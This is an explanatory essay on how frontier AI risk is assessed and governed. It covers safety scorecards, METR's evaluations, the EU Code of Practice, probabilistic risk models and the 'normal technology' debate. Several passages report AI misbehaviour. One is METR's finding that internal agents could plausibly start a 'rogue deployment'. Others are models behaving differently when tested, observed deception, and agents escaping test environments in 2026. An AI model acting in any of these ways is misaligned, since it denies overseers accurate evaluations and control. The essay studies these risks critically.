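The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades the companies that build frontier AI. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. A company's overall score is the average of its grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

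| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people. It counts for about a sixth of the total, the same as information sharing. An F there would have lowered Anthropic's score to about 2.4, still the best of the nine. The last column is therefore more useful than the overall grade to a reader worried about a permanent catastrophe.

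SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will manage severe risks. Its raters ask how a company identifies risks, whether it has set measurable thresholds for the risk it will tolerate, what it will do to reduce risks and who is in charge. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest at 35%, OpenAI scored 33%, and no company was rated above "weak". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used SaferAI's analysis for its section on frameworks, so agreement between the two scorecards is not independent confirmation.

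Critics object that a scorecard of this kind measures what companies publish and promise, while the danger comes from what their models do. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. On this view, a company with a long, well-written framework could outscore a careful company that publishes little.

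The Future of Life Institute replies that it chose indicators that favour what companies have demonstrably done over what they have promised. Its section on current harms, for instance, uses results from safety tests and attempts to break models' safeguards. In 2026 the institute itself called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", and the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause.

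That reply works for the parts of the index based on tests, but less well for frameworks and existential safety, where most of the evidence comes from documents. The institute conceded in 2025 that it cannot verify companies' claims, has to assume that their official reports are true, and struggles to tell a secretive company from a careless one. The index is good evidence that a company has retreated from a promise, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous its models are.

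The choice of graders matters too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several of the seven share serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much a different panel would have changed the result. Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to modify, even though customers can then add their own safeguards. The institute admitted in 2025 that its emphasis on self-governance and disclosure might count against Chinese companies.

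### Testing models from the inside

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in California that evaluates the capabilities of AI models. In its best-known evaluation, METR records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, and AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR says a model has a "time horizon" of four hours if it completes nearly all the one-hour tasks, half the four-hour tasks and few of the sixteen-hour ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the leading models can complete has doubled about every four months.

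METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but did worse on work that takes judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

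In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in a real job. Naam's reasons are that tasks a machine can mark are tidier than real work, and that OpenAI's records of its own AI use from June to October showed much slower growth than the chart would predict. The November results fit the first of these reasons. Even a perfect measure of ability would be closer to the Red Book's hazard identification than to a full risk assessment, because it would leave out who will use the model, for what, and with which safeguards.

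METR has begun to study those other parts as well. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This conclusion is not a probability estimate, but a grader working from public documents could not have examined those models at all.

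Access also lets METR check a company's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using unpublished material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It used data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was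 higher because it included unreleased models. Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

Readers can't check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under the agreement behind it, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping other developers. METR could still say that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement.

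### Access, money and influence

| | What the assessors can see | Who pays | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Risk Framework | The company's own data | Each partner pays its own way | The company |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | What the public agency knows and discloses | The agency, once a government adopts it | The agency, under whatever rules bind it |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents and a voluntary survey | Donors | Companies, if the publicity moves them |
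| METR | Internal models and data, by agreement | Donors, with free model access from developers | The developer, if it chooses |

An assessor that takes no money from a company may still have other ties to it. Two of the four people who wrote AI Now's 2018 proposal worked at Google and Microsoft at the time, although the proposal was about government software. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but this doesn't seem to have made its reviewers lenient, since they have now given his company xAI a failing grade. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it needs AI companies' permission to test their internal models. It also has to raise money, and told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025).

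There is less evidence that this work changes what AI companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's index was already affecting internal discussions. Five of the nine companies answered its 2026 survey, up from three of seven a year earlier, which suggests that more of them care about their grade. But it is hard to find a decision that the grade changed, and the four highest-scoring companies have all weakened their pledges to pause.

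METR's finding against the February report did not oblige Anthropic to do anything either. An evaluator that needs a developer's invitation has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be, and developers' recent offers to host evaluators don't remove that reason. But METR published its criticism in May, and by August Anthropic had let it back in and given it access to unreleased models.

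## The view that established risk assessment can be extended to advanced AI

METR and Anthropic agreed between themselves on what METR could examine. Engineers who assess a reactor or an airliner instead follow a common procedure, with limits set in advance. Some researchers think AI developers should do the same, and that much of the procedure already exists.

Supporters of this view start with the history of nuclear power. Engineers had little experience of serious reactor accidents when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. Its analysts concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than a burst main pipe, which had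 worried designers most. In the accident at Three Mile Island four years later, coolant leaked through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening.

Aviation's crash investigations and pilot reports likewise made flying much safer, even as aircraft grew larger and more complicated.

The side effects of medicines were once too vague to count, and sceptics now say the same about the harms of AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that let researchers count side effects. AI may look hard to assess partly because nobody has built the equivalent institutions yet.

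Another argument for estimating a risk is practical, since a government that declines to do so still has to decide whether to allow the product, and then relies on a guess that nobody can inspect. Jackson and colleagues want risk models to give officials enough information for a reasonable decision, and don't expect the models to predict the future.

None of these researchers claims that the old methods will work unchanged. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI developers' new safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. On this view, developers should start by applying the established methods properly.

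### The European Code of Practice, step by step

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is an official attempt to extend established risk assessment to advanced AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Independent experts led the drafting, with Marta Ziosi as one of the vice-chairs. Developers can choose to sign the Code as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act, but officials can enforce those duties whether or not a company signs.

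The chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Suppose a company wants to release a model that is very good at writing software.

The company starts by identifying the risks. It must always consider cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios showing how each harm could come about. For the software model, one scenario might involve criminals who lock a small firm's files and demand a ransom. The company should consider what the model can do, what it tends to do, such as inventing facts, and what it can reach, such as a web browser or a company's network.

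Next, the company analyses the risks. It tests the model, gathers outside information such as incident reports, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It may express the result in words ("moderate"), as a grid of probability against impact, or as a range of percentages and euros. Independent evaluators must take part in the testing unless the company can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define the phrase and that experts have not agreed on a definition.

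The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote in advance. It sorts models into tiers, mainly by capability, and must leave a safety margin below the tier it considers unacceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for models that improve after testing, testers who fail to bring out a model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. For example, if the company would refuse to release a model that can break into a test network in half its attempts, it might set its limit at a quarter. A template framework that METR (2025) drew mainly from the chapter also has a heading for estimating when the developer will reach higher tiers.

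If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess the model again, or not proceed. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse, or give the strongest version only to customers it has checked. It also has to protect the model from theft, since a thief could run a stolen copy without the company's monitoring.

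Under the Code, the company keeps collecting evidence after release about how people use the model and what goes wrong, and it repeats the whole assessment when the evidence changes. The Red Book's four steps, by contrast, end with an estimate, which officials then use. Repeating the assessment suits a product that its maker updates every few months.

But the company also defines acceptable risk for itself. The Code has no equivalent of the British limits on a worker's yearly chance of death, so two companies with the same evidence could follow every step and reach opposite decisions.

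### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must take action, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. One example would be the ability to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the chance of a given harm. For example, a government might require that the chance of somebody using a model to kill more than 1,000 people stay below 1 in 100,000 a year.

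Most frontier developers rely on capability thresholds, which testers can check before release without knowing how many terrorists there are or how well laboratories screen their customers. But because these thresholds leave out such factors, they are a poor measure of the size of the danger, as is METR's time horizon. Ziosi and colleagues add that when a threshold isn't linked to a particular harm, developers find it harder to justify a safeguard or judge how strong it should be.

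In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair for the Code, recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much and use that limit to help set its capability thresholds. It would then base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because it can measure capability more reliably than risk. If laboratories later got much better at refusing suspicious DNA orders, the same model would create less risk, and the company could raise its capability threshold without changing its risk limit.

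Under this arrangement, someone still has to estimate the risk to work out what level of ability would breach the limit. The advantage is that the company makes the estimate early, when it has less money at stake, and outsiders can criticise it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators would ultimately be the most legitimate bodies to set the risk limits.

California's law on frontier AI sets only the severity half of a risk threshold. It defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an event.

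### Probabilistic models of AI risk

To use a risk threshold, a company needs a way to convert a test result into an amount of harm. Two groups have adapted older methods to do this.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors, sets out the first method. Assessors begin by listing an AI system's features, whereas a nuclear engineer can begin by listing parts that may break. The features are the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. The assessors trace forward from each feature to possible harms, then backward from each harm to the features that would make it possible. Tracing in both directions may catch dangers that they would miss by tracing in only one.

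The assessors also consider how a harm might grow, for instance if small errors accumulate or an attacker exploits them. They put each risk in a band, record their assumptions and doubts, and collect the results in a report card. Bands are less precise than the single frequencies in a reactor study, which is sensible when there is no record of past failures.

SaferAI, which also rates company frameworks, tries to quantify the chain of events leading to harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, its researchers choose a representative attack, split it into steps and use past data to estimate how much harm it does without AI. Experts then look at a model's scores on relevant tests and estimate how much it would help an attacker at each step, giving ranges to reflect their uncertainty. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times to produce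 a distribution of possible annual losses.

SaferAI has built nine such models of cybercrime. Its researchers found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they studied. In some cases AI let criminals do something new, and in others it let them attack more often or with less skill.

A ransom attack on small firms shows how the calculation works. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
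|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks each year | 40 | 180 |
| Loss per successful attack | €250,000 | €300,000 |
| Expected loss each year | €10 million | €54 million |

None of the four inputs more than doubles, but the expected loss rises more than fivefold. A laboratory test that measured only the chance of success would show a 50% increase and miss most of the rise in expected loss.

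The chance of success is itself the product of three probabilities. Suppose that without the model, 20% of attempts persuade an employee to open a bad attachment, 25% of those get the criminals into the firm's main network, and 40% of those lock the files before anyone notices. The chance of success is then 2%. With the model, the first two figures rise to 25% and 30%, which gives 3%. If firms then halve the last figure to 20% by keeping better backups, the expected loss with the model falls from €54 million to €27 million. An official can learn from this where to spend money, even if the totals are badly wrong.

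Jackson and several co-authors have proposed a different kind of model, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. They designed it to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold, and it can include defences as well as attacks. The network gets large quickly, because an event that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 separate probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

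### Work that is still missing

Supporters of these methods have published long lists of problems with them. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management and sorted the problems by cause: experts disagree, the established method doesn't fit AI, or people know what to do but aren't doing it properly. Jackson's paper came from a workshop of 22 experts, and its eleven authors include Wisakanto and four people from SaferAI.

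| Stage | Unsolved problem | How Ziosi and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Including misuse that developers could foresee | Poor implementation |
| Planning | Tying the limit on acceptable risk to actual harm | Poor fit with established methods |
| Identification | Finding events that have never happened | Poor fit with established methods |
| Identification | Knowing how well safeguards work | No consensus |
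| Analysis | Predicting real-world effects from tests | No consensus |
| Analysis | Combining tests, incidents and usage data | Poor fit with established methods |

Many of the problems look like ordinary unfinished work. Tests often understate what an AI model can do, because the testers give it fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than a determined user would. Small changes in the wording of a task can also change the result. Better reporting standards would help, as would tests designed for a specific scenario instead of a general score for "cyber ability".

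Researchers can check parts of a risk model without waiting for a disaster. If the ransom model assumes that AI raises the chance of reaching a firm's main network from 25% to 30%, they can recruit volunteers, let half use the AI and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and think researchers have barely explored it. The volunteers would not behave exactly like criminals, but the experiment would be better than asking experts to guess.

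Evidence on AI safeguards is also limited. Many are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record in use, whereas engineers have decades of data on valves. This weakens both the mitigation stage and the decision about whether to release a model, which requires a company to judge the risk that remains after its safeguards. The evidence should improve with time and honest reporting, provided the safeguards don't change faster than anyone can study them.

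Incident records have a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the public databases depend heavily on voluntary reports, so they contain the incidents that attracted attention, which may not be the most common or the worst. They classify linking usage data to real harm as a poor fit with traditional methods, but much of the difficulty looks more like a shortage of reporting rules. Participants in Jackson's workshop suggested copying NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, which a neutral body runs because airlines were reluctant to give their data directly to a regulator.

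Developers also need to agree on what to compare a new model with. Many report marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline, which may be the world before AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Suppose each release may add at most €20 million a year in losses. If five releases in a row each add €15 million compared with the one before, all five pass, even though together they add €75 million a year. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning about this "boiling frog" effect.

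The ransom example has the same weakness. Once firms have better backups, the expected loss with the model is €27 million. That is €17 million more than the original €10 million baseline, so the model passes. But better backups would also have reduced the expected loss without the model to €5 million, and against that baseline the model adds €22 million and fails. A regulator could settle this without any new science by choosing one baseline and publishing it, though companies would probably fight over the choice.

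### Problems that more data may not solve

Unlike formaldehyde, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, and its errors can look like correct answers. Any set of scenarios therefore covers only part of the risk. Workshop participants thought many current risk models may in effect give a lower bound, which the true risk probably exceeds.

A lower bound can still be useful. If the scenarios analysts have studied are enough to exceed the limit, the company should not release the model. A lower bound can also help a government choose between better backups and better spam filters. But a low total does not establish that a model is safe, because analysts may have left out the worst scenario. This is a central problem for the method, since the Code asks a company to decide whether a risk is acceptable, which requires something closer to an upper bound.

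Another problem is that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose each of the four inputs in the ransom example has an even chance of doubling and otherwise stays the same. The chance that all four double, raising losses sixteenfold, is 1 in 16 if they are independent, but 1 in 2 if they all depend on one underlying skill and so double together. Dependence also raises average losses from about 5 times the original level to 8.5 times.

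Analysts can include these links between inputs, but a model with five inputs has ten pairs to consider and a model with ten has 45. They rarely have data for each pair, so a more realistic model may contain more guesses. More research would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, and would help most in cybercrime, where there are many attacks to study.

Risk assessments can also go out of date, because attackers change their methods when defenders improve and developers release new AI models while analysts are still assessing the old ones. Jackson and colleagues favour updating a risk model on fixed dates and also when something important happens, such as a major release or a new kind of attack. That seems right, but the workshop participants doubted that the field has the people or money to keep up.

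AI systems may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. This difficulty has no close parallel in reactor engineering, because a valve doesn't change how it works when it is inspected. Extra testing cannot fully solve the problem if assessors have reason to doubt that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

Nobody can check a risk model's predictions about the worst AI harms against a record of outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but there has been no AI catastrophe, and an AI risk model exists partly to prevent one. Researchers can study the AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 as near misses, but they can't use them to calculate a failure rate for a catastrophe that would need many further steps.

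Analysts fill these gaps with expert judgement. Few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well enough to help, and interviewing them properly takes time. Some researchers therefore ask AI models to play the part of the experts. The models' estimates sometimes agree closely with those of human experts, but the experts disagree among themselves, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. It is also circular to rely on AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are, especially if the concern is that they may mislead people.

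Jackson and colleagues propose building several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If one predicts losses of €10 million and another €100 million, but both rank the same safeguard first, a government can reasonably start with that safeguard. It still would not know whether to permit an AI model if the limit on predicted losses were €20 million. Agreement among the risk models would also be weaker evidence if they all relied on the same few experts.

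For similar reasons, the method's supporters do not want to base every decision on probability. In a companion paper, SaferAI's researchers argue for guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable in all cases, and for probabilistic assessment of the rest. Jackson and colleagues also see risk models as one source of evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

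### Harms that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* is mainly about the missing scenario. It sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who works from past events sees only the first group. Carpenter and colleagues use the writer Nassim Taleb's term for this mistake, the "Lucretius problem", which is the assumption that the worst thing people have seen is the worst that can happen.

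They propose a routine for moving events from the third group to the second:

1. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where somebody could have stopped it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the story is and how much damage it would do.
3. A coordinating agency adds the result to the estimates for known events, publishes it and asks for another story.

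The US Treasury already does something like this for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had not happened, in which a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters because vivid stories can make unlikely events seem probable. A sceptical underwriter can read a frightening story and still give it a probability close to zero. The separation fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. According to the paper, false alarms are most likely in the early rounds, when one bad estimate has the most weight.

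The paper gives a formula for what an analyst misses by not doing the exercise. For one kind of catastrophe, the error is (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where λ is how often the imagined events would happen each year, ξ is their average cost, and π is the share of the risk that the analyst would have noticed anyway. If the events would happen once in 50 years and cost $10 billion each, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who would have noticed 30% of the risk underestimates that loss by 0.7 × $200 million, or $140 million a year.

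That error is relative to the underwriters' estimate, which may also be wrong. The formula shows that leaving out a real danger makes a total too low, but not whether the underwriters' probability is right. The Atlanta exercise doesn't test that probability either, because the Treasury asked for losses and not for the chance of an attack. Insurers know roughly what buildings and businesses in Atlanta are worth, but they might have no good basis for estimating the losses from a new kind of AI disaster or its probability.

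The scenarios could be worth writing even if nobody trusts the numbers. A story about a stolen pathogen might show that one laboratory check would have stopped the chain of events, and a government can introduce that check without knowing the exact risk. Writing scenarios therefore helps more with the Code's identification and mitigation steps than with deciding what risk is acceptable.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that the list will always omit some harms, and that the people who write the scenarios may favour dramatic events or dangers they already understand. A long list could also make officials too confident that little is missing. Criminals could read published scenarios, and an AI system with harmful aims could avoid the actions people had prepared for and choose one they had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although fewer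 people could then find the mistakes in them.

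## The view that existing regulators and recovery from harm are enough

If every list of AI's possible harms is incomplete, a government might do better to spend less on listing them and more on limiting and repairing damage. People who take this view would leave most of the work to the regulators who already know hospitals, banks and roads. They also argue that rules written to prevent imagined catastrophes do harm by delaying technologies that would have helped people.

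### Why the use may matter more than the model

Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection.

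Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the best-known statement of the view. A health regulator who understands hospital routines has a fair chance of catching such a mistake, but someone who tests a general-purpose model before release doesn't know which hospital will use it, or for what.

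Narayanan and Kapoor say the same about misuse. A persuasive email can be used to advertise a product or to steal passwords, and the model writing it has no information about which the user intends. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

Sector regulators do less well when a harm is hard to trace to its cause. Investigators can examine a car after a crash, but it is much harder to show that an app's recommendations made a teenager depressed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators have been slow to act on social media, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. A fault in one popular model could also appear in hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day, and each regulator would see only part of the problem.

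### The cost of delay

Supporters of "permissionless innovation" want governments to let people try new technologies by default and deal with harm afterwards, mostly through the courts, insurance and existing agencies. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, uses driverless cars to argue for this approach. Human drivers killed about 40,000 people in the United States in 2016, and the article cites an estimate that driverless cars could cut road deaths by up to 90%. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, used a model to project that a regulatory delay of 5% would lead to 15,500 more deaths and a delay of 25% to 112,400 more.

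Delay does cause deaths, and officials easily overlook them because nobody can name the victims. But the calculation assumes that the cars are as safe as their makers hope, and a regulator needs to find out whether they are. The article also blames the US drug regulator for up to 15,000 deaths from the late approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, without counting the patients the same caution protected from bad drugs.

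The later history of driverless cars only partly supports the magazine article. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Waymo, which released its cars cautiously, did better than Cruise, which moved faster and lost its licence. They credit the market for much of this, but also the threat that officials would revoke a licence. The magazine article's argument covers most uses of AI, but it makes an exception for "existential threats", which worry people most and which it says may need more serious control.

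### Wildavsky on trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this view a theoretical basis in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that the same activity usually brings both safety and danger. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run but less likely to have one the rest of the time, so a ban on everything that raises risk would leave people less healthy.

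Wildavsky called efforts to prevent harm in advance "anticipation" and the ability to cope with harm once it appears "resilience". Money spent on anticipation may go toward dangers that never arrive, and it leaves less for dangers that nobody predicted. Wealth, knowledge and adaptable institutions help with both kinds of danger. For example, a good hospital system is useful after an earthquake or during an epidemic, while a stockpile of one vaccine protects against only one disease.

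Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and resilience elsewhere. He also wanted people to learn from many small trials. Suppose a medical program makes a dangerous error with 1 patient in 100. A hospital that tries it on 300 patients should expect about three errors, while a company that switches it on for a million patients at once should expect 10,000. AI companies often release a model to millions of people on the same day, so his argument supports gradual releases at least as well as it supports light regulation.

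The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected, in a discussion of nuclear power, that trial and error is acceptable only if the errors are likely to be small and people can recognise them quickly. Wildavsky thought that a society which demands guarantees before each trial gives up the knowledge that trials produce. That is a good answer when a mistake causes financial losses, or even many deaths, because the survivors can learn from it. But resilience requires survivors who have enough time to act between the first sign of trouble and the worst of the damage, so it offers no protection against extinction and little against a permanent loss of control over AI.

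### "AI as Normal Technology"

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, they mean that people can keep it under control as a tool, without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and that its effects on society will take decades. They also call electricity normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

They expect slow change because an invention has to pass through several stages. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations then rearrange their work. Electric generators had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but in a 2026 interview with Yascha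 Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take decades.

Slow adoption would give people time to build controls. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, alarms, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on access, such as keeping an AI agent that books flights out of the payroll system. They don't want a person to approve every action, because a busy person soon approves everything. They also expect organisations to try a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that steals when told to fetch paperclips quickly would never be given more responsible work.

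The difficulty is that a system may behave well in minor jobs only because it has not yet had a reason or an opportunity to behave badly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

They propose a policy of resilience, in which governments fund early-warning systems, require reports of AI incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. These measures would be useful even if their view of AI's future is wrong. They also favour competition and openly released models, which anyone can download and modify, so that a few companies do not hold all the power. But they admit that open models could make an uncontrollable superintelligence more likely, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Nobody can recall a model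 once people have copied it, so a government that changed course could stop only later releases.

### Missing probabilities and unstated assumptions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should not be based on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They say forecasters have no past catastrophes to count and no precise model, so they can offer only personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

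They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question.

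The asteroid comparison supports more research, which Narayanan and Kapoor want, but it gives less support to waiting. The astronomers had seven years and could watch the asteroid without making it more dangerous, whereas AI developers may have to build a system to learn whether it is dangerous. If nothing in the past is similar enough to AI to give a probability of catastrophe, the history of electricity is not a firm basis for expecting AI to stay under control either.

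In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, technology assessment researchers at Karlsruhe and Fribourg, examined the academic literature behind these warnings. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria left 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of the researchers read each one.

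Many of the papers defined AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness without showing how a machine would acquire either. Numerical forecasts were common and hard to reconcile. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that building on language models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%, while Dung argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation look objective. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on. Thorstad was an exception, and argued that physical limits and declining returns to research make runaway growth implausible.

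This is useful evidence that much of the academic literature is poorly argued, but weaker evidence about the danger itself, because a conclusion can be true even if many of its supporters argue for it badly. An AI system would not need to be conscious to break into a power company's computers. The review also left out the books and online essays that, according to its introduction, dominate the debate, and its search ended two years before the events of 2026.

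### How Narayanan and Kapoor responded to 2026

Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that Thompson accepted their economics but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified restrictions on what companies may release.

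In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan separated two arguments that readers often confuse. Slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs, but it does not protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new model without reorganising a workplace. Protection from criminals depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs have found software faults faster than people for years, and that defenders gained a great deal because they had the same programs and better access to their own systems. They concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet.

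They oppose strict limits on who may have powerful models, partly because openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. But they admit that governments have done little of this, which they blame on the slow and fragmented way the US government works. Any comparison of resilience with regulation should therefore consider how much of each governments are likely to carry out.

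They revised their view further because AI agents escaped from tests in 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter that September, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking.

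These are large concessions because their original essay treated deployment as the main source of risk, so the speed of research mattered less than the speed of adoption. But an agent that escapes during a test can do harm before the developer sells it, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories does nothing to prevent that. The economic forecast may still be right, but it no longer gives governments much assurance that they have time.

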